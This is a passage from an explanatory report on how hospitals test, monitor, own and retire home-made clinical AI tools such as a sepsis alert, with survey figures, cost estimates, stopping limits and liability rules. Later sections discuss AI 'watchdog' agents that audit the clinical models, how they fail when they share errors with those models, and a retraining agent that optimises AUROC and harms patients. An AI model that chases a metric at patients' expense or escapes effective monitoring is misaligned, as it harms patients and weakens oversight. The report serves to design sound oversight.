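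| Hospitals | Use predictive models | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |

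Testing had become more common since 2023, when 63% of hospitals tested most or all models for accuracy and 44% for bias. But hospitals reported on their own testing, about half of those invited replied, and 15% to 21% didn't know the answer, depending on the question. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey with a slightly larger group of model users and got lower figures, such as 65.6% for accuracy. It also found that about a third of these hospitals did none of the three checks for most of their models.

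Small hospitals test models for accuracy less often than large ones, but the gap is only 9 percentage points, compared with 35 points between independent hospitals and members of a system. System members likely test more because one team can test a model for the whole system. The survey question counted such testing, so some of the 76% that reported testing may have used patients from a different hospital in the group, where results can be quite different.

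The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes an earlier analysis in which researchers suggested that some hospitals may skip the tests because of cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires them. The researchers also found that hospitals that had built their own models tested more often. That is encouraging, but those hospitals probably had data scientists on staff, and a doctor with a coding agent may not have any.

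A hospital can test a bought model on its past records straight away, but it can't test a home-made model on the records used to train it. At a small hospital with eight sepsis cases a month, three years of records contain 288 cases, enough for a useful test of accuracy. If a doctor has already trained a model on those records, collecting 100 new cases to test it would take about a year. So the hospital should tell staff to set aside the most recent year of records before they start building a model.

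The test should also compare groups of patients. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* shows how the University of California, Davis, did this for its own model of unplanned hospital and emergency visits. The researchers compared the model's predicted risks for the next 12 months with what happened to patients of different ethnic groups, genders and neighbourhoods. If the model predicts a 10% risk for two groups, but 10% of one and 15% of the other are admitted, it is underestimating the second group's need for help.

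### What a review costs

Published costs for reviewing a single model are scarce. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes audits of two models at Stanford that help doctors decide which patients to talk to about end-of-life care. The two audits took 115 person-hours in total, over eight to ten months. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is $5,750 per model, about 70 times the computing cost of one of the Aachen image models.

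At that rate, no hospital can fully audit everything its staff make. Suppose the committee's list has 60 tools. Fully auditing all of them would take about 3,500 hours, or two people working full time for a year. If the committee sorts them and finds that 45 are harmless and need half an hour each, 12 need ten hours each and three need the full audit, the total drops to about 320 hours. This works only if the committee sorts correctly, because a sepsis alert mistaken for an administrative tool would get only a half-hour review.

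Monitoring eventually takes more hours than the initial audit because it continues for as long as the model is in use. If each month an analyst spends four hours on the sepsis alert and a doctor spends five hours reading patient records, monitoring takes 108 hours a year, nearly twice as long as the initial audit. Monitoring ten such models would take more than half of a full-time job. Small hospitals will struggle to find those hours. Taylor (2026), in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, reports on an Oklahoma researcher who wants investment in hospitals that can't afford to evaluate and introduce AI safely.

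### An owner and an end date

In ASTP's survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. ASTP compares this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same financial models. Several groups may well find more faults than one would, but when an alert misfires at night, one person needs the authority to turn it off, and the nurses need to know who that is.

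The doctor who built the tool is often a poor choice of owner, because junior doctors move between hospitals and few people judge their own work strictly. It is better for the head of the ward to own the tool, with the builder as technical adviser and someone in IT able to stop it at any hour.

Approval should last for a fixed time, say 12 months, after which the tool stops running unless the committee renews the approval. An end date guards against tools staying in use after the people who understood them have left, as happened in Ontario. The removal plan should list the accounts and scheduled jobs to delete, along with any routine checks that staff gave up because of the tool, so that they can restart those checks before the tool is removed.

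The hospital should log every score the tool gives and which patient it was for. English family doctors use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate the risk of heart disease. When one version was found to have been misreading medical codes, doctors had to review seven years of patients again. Without a log, a hospital couldn't tell which patients to call back.

### What to watch

A model's performance can drift even when its code stays the same. The cause can be sudden, such as a laboratory starting to report lactate in different units, or slow, such as a new cancer unit bringing sicker patients to the hospital. Doctors may also change their habits. If they start ordering blood cultures earlier, a model that uses culture orders as a predictor will raise more alerts even though the patients are no sicker.

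No single measure catches all of these, and the fastest ones show the least about patients.

| Measure | For the sepsis alert | Time needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of stays with a lactate result, and its usual range | Hours to days | The inputs can look normal while the predictions are wrong |
| Alert rate | About 100 a month | Days to weeks | It also rises in a bad flu season |
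| Overrides | Share of alerts that the doctor rejects after seeing the patient | Weeks | It falls if staff accept alerts without thinking |
| Calibration | Of patients given a 10% risk, 8% to 12% develop sepsis | Months | Treatment changes who gets sepsis |
| Outcomes | Sepsis cases missed, and deaths | Months to years | Many other things affect them |

Complaints from staff are a weak substitute for these measures. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that a European university hospital built into its own records system. During a one-month pilot, 28 doctors used it and gave feedback. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over five months, but feedback fell. Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

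Monitoring should also cover different groups of patients. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* is a rare example of a planned follow-up. The study took place one year after the launch of a model that finds people with undiagnosed high blood pressure, and it compared the model's performance across demographic groups. Such a model is hard to judge because people who seldom see a doctor may have unrecorded high blood pressure, so the model can look wrong when it correctly flags them.

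### Why a good model can seem to get worse

When an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, which can make the model look worse than it is. Suppose that in one month 33 patients are heading for sepsis and the model raises 100 alerts, 20 of them for those patients. If early treatment prevents sepsis in five of the 20, the record will show 15 correct alerts instead of 20, and the share of sepsis cases the model appears to catch will fall from 61% (20 of 33) to 54% (15 of 28).

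| | Silent trial | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recorded as having sepsis | 33 | 28 |
| Of those, flagged by the model | 20 | 15 |
| Share of cases caught | 61% | 54% |
| False alerts for each true one | 4.0 | 5.7 |

In the silent trial, the model met both requirements in the sample profile by catching at least 60% of cases and giving at most four false alerts for each true one. After it protects five patients, it no longer meets either requirement.

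Retraining on the new records makes this worse. The five patients now appear in the data as people who had worrying signs and stayed well, so the next version learns to give such patients lower scores. It raises fewer alerts for them, staff treat them later, and some of them develop sepsis. An agent told to retrain the model every month and maximise its AUROC would cause this even if its code had no errors.

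An alert can also look correct because it prompted the orders that define sepsis. This opposite effect can cancel out the one above, so a steady score doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

The hospital can reduce the problem by recording what staff did after each alert, so that it can analyse treated patients separately. Launching the model ward by ward also lets the hospital compare wards with and without it. A doctor can also read a sample of the "false" alerts and judge how many were for patients in real danger.

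### A stopping limit with numbers

A stopping limit is a result at which the hospital turns off the alerts without further debate. The committee should set it before launch, while nobody has a stake in keeping the tool. A limit that is too tight can stop a sound model by chance, and one that is too loose can leave a failing model in use.

Suppose the sepsis alert catches 60% of cases when it works properly. A committee might decide to stop using it if it catches fewer than half in any month. With 33 cases a month, a working alert would fall below half by chance about 12% of the time, or once every eight months, and staff would soon stop taking the limit seriously.

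Judging the model on each batch of 100 cases, which takes about three months to collect, works better. A sound model would catch 60 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. Its chance of catching 49 or fewer is about 1.7%, so if the hospital stopped the model at that limit, it would stop a sound one by mistake about once in 15 years. If the model's true detection rate had dropped to 40%, each batch would have a 97% chance of triggering a stop.

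This reliability comes with a delay. If the drop came at the start of a batch, the model would miss about 20 more patients than usual before the limit applied. The committee therefore needs a faster limit for sudden failures. The alert goes off about 3.3 times a day, so the chance of two whole days without one is about 0.1%. If that happens, IT should check the data feed the same day. A model that is working properly would trigger this check about once in two years.

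Successful early treatment can make the model appear to miss a larger share of cases. If treatment prevented sepsis in ten of the 20 patients flagged each month, the record would show that the model caught ten of 23 cases, or 43%. The limit on missed cases would then stop the model when it was helping most. So when the limit is reached, the hospital should silence the alerts but keep the model running in the background. A doctor should then read about 30 records of flagged patients who did not develop sepsis, which might take a day.

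If those records show that staff treated real infections early, the hospital can turn the alerts back on. If they don't, the model stays silent for another 100 cases. Without alerts, the model can't prompt treatment that prevents the sepsis it predicted, so a sound model should return to about 60%, and one that has drifted will stay low. The hospital should read the records first because, if the model is sound, three months of silence in this example would lead to about 30 cases of sepsis that the alerts would have prevented.

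### Watchdog agents

The "watchdog" agents that Pujol and colleagues propose could save much of the 108 hours a year. An agent can check every alert instead of a sample, detect when a predictor goes missing, and compare a model's score with what the nurses wrote that evening. It could also draft the monthly report.

Watchdog systems may share errors with the clinical model they audit. Suppose the model gives 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a watchdog whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's misjudges 10% of all outputs. It would miss about 10 of the wrong outputs and flag about 90 of the 900 correct ones, so staff would see about 90 real problems among 180 flags. If both rely on the same language model or the same faulty record, the watchdog might miss 70 of the wrong outputs. With the same 90 false flags, staff would then see about 30 real problems among 120 flags.

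Shared errors could come from several places:

- **The same language model.** Separate runs of one agent made the same mistake in the Moorfields eye study.
- **The same data.** If the laboratory feed gives the wrong units, both the model and the watchdog see a normal lactate.
- **The same labels.** If doctors never suspected sepsis, the record contains no sepsis for the watchdog to find.

Pujol and colleagues report no test of the idea, and the nearest evidence comes from research projects rather than hospital wards. The automated checker that Luo and colleagues tested made too many mistakes to be used for more than a first check, even when it had the code and logs.

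A hospital could run its own test of the watchdog on stored data in a few days. It would copy the sepsis model's past output and plant faults in the copy, such as a changed unit, a missing feed, a lower threshold for one ward and a slow loss of calibration. It would then record how many faults the watchdog found, how quickly it found them, and how many false alarms it raised on an untouched copy. It should run the same test on simple rules that need no AI, such as the two-day silence check. If those rules find nearly as many faults, the watchdog isn't worth its cost.

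The watchdog is more likely to add something if it uses a different company's language model and can read information that the clinical model doesn't have, such as the discharge letter. The watchdog is also another AI tool on the committee's list, with its own owner, tests and end date.

### Who is responsible when a home-made tool harms a patient

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes American malpractice law as lagging behind the use of AI and leaving liability unclear for doctors, health systems and manufacturers. It adds that the standard of care may come to include AI, so a doctor might face a claim for not using an AI tool. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) notes that no national policy or governance structure guides AI that isn't a medical device.

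The AMA published the most detailed proposal, a framework, in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that doctors, developers and the organisations that put a tool into use would each be responsible for their own part. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who pays if a patient sues.

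In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It also wants hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors if they required staff to use the product. These are requests from a doctors' organisation, not law.

They also fit home-made tools badly. The framework divides responsibility among the developer, the user and the hospital that puts the tool into use, but a doctor who builds a sepsis alert over a weekend may be both developer and user. There is also no vendor to share the cost of a claim. Legal protection for doctors who use a product as intended may not cover the doctor who decided its intended use. A colleague who follows the alert in good faith has a better case, especially if the hospital told staff to use it.

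In England, SSLMCs warns practices that liability for unsafe or non-compliant use of AI transcription "will sit locally with the practice or individual". The guidance is about bought software, but a practice that made its own tool would find it even harder to shift liability to someone else.

Committees can settle part of this themselves. The approval document can state that the builder did the work as part of the job and that the hospital accepts the tool for a stated use. The hospital can also ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers software made by staff. Doctors who use an unapproved tool have neither document, which gives them a practical reason to declare it. If something goes wrong, the hospital can also report it to an outside organisation. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, now accepts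 reports of AI errors from healthcare providers. Such a report could warn other hospitals that have copied the same code.
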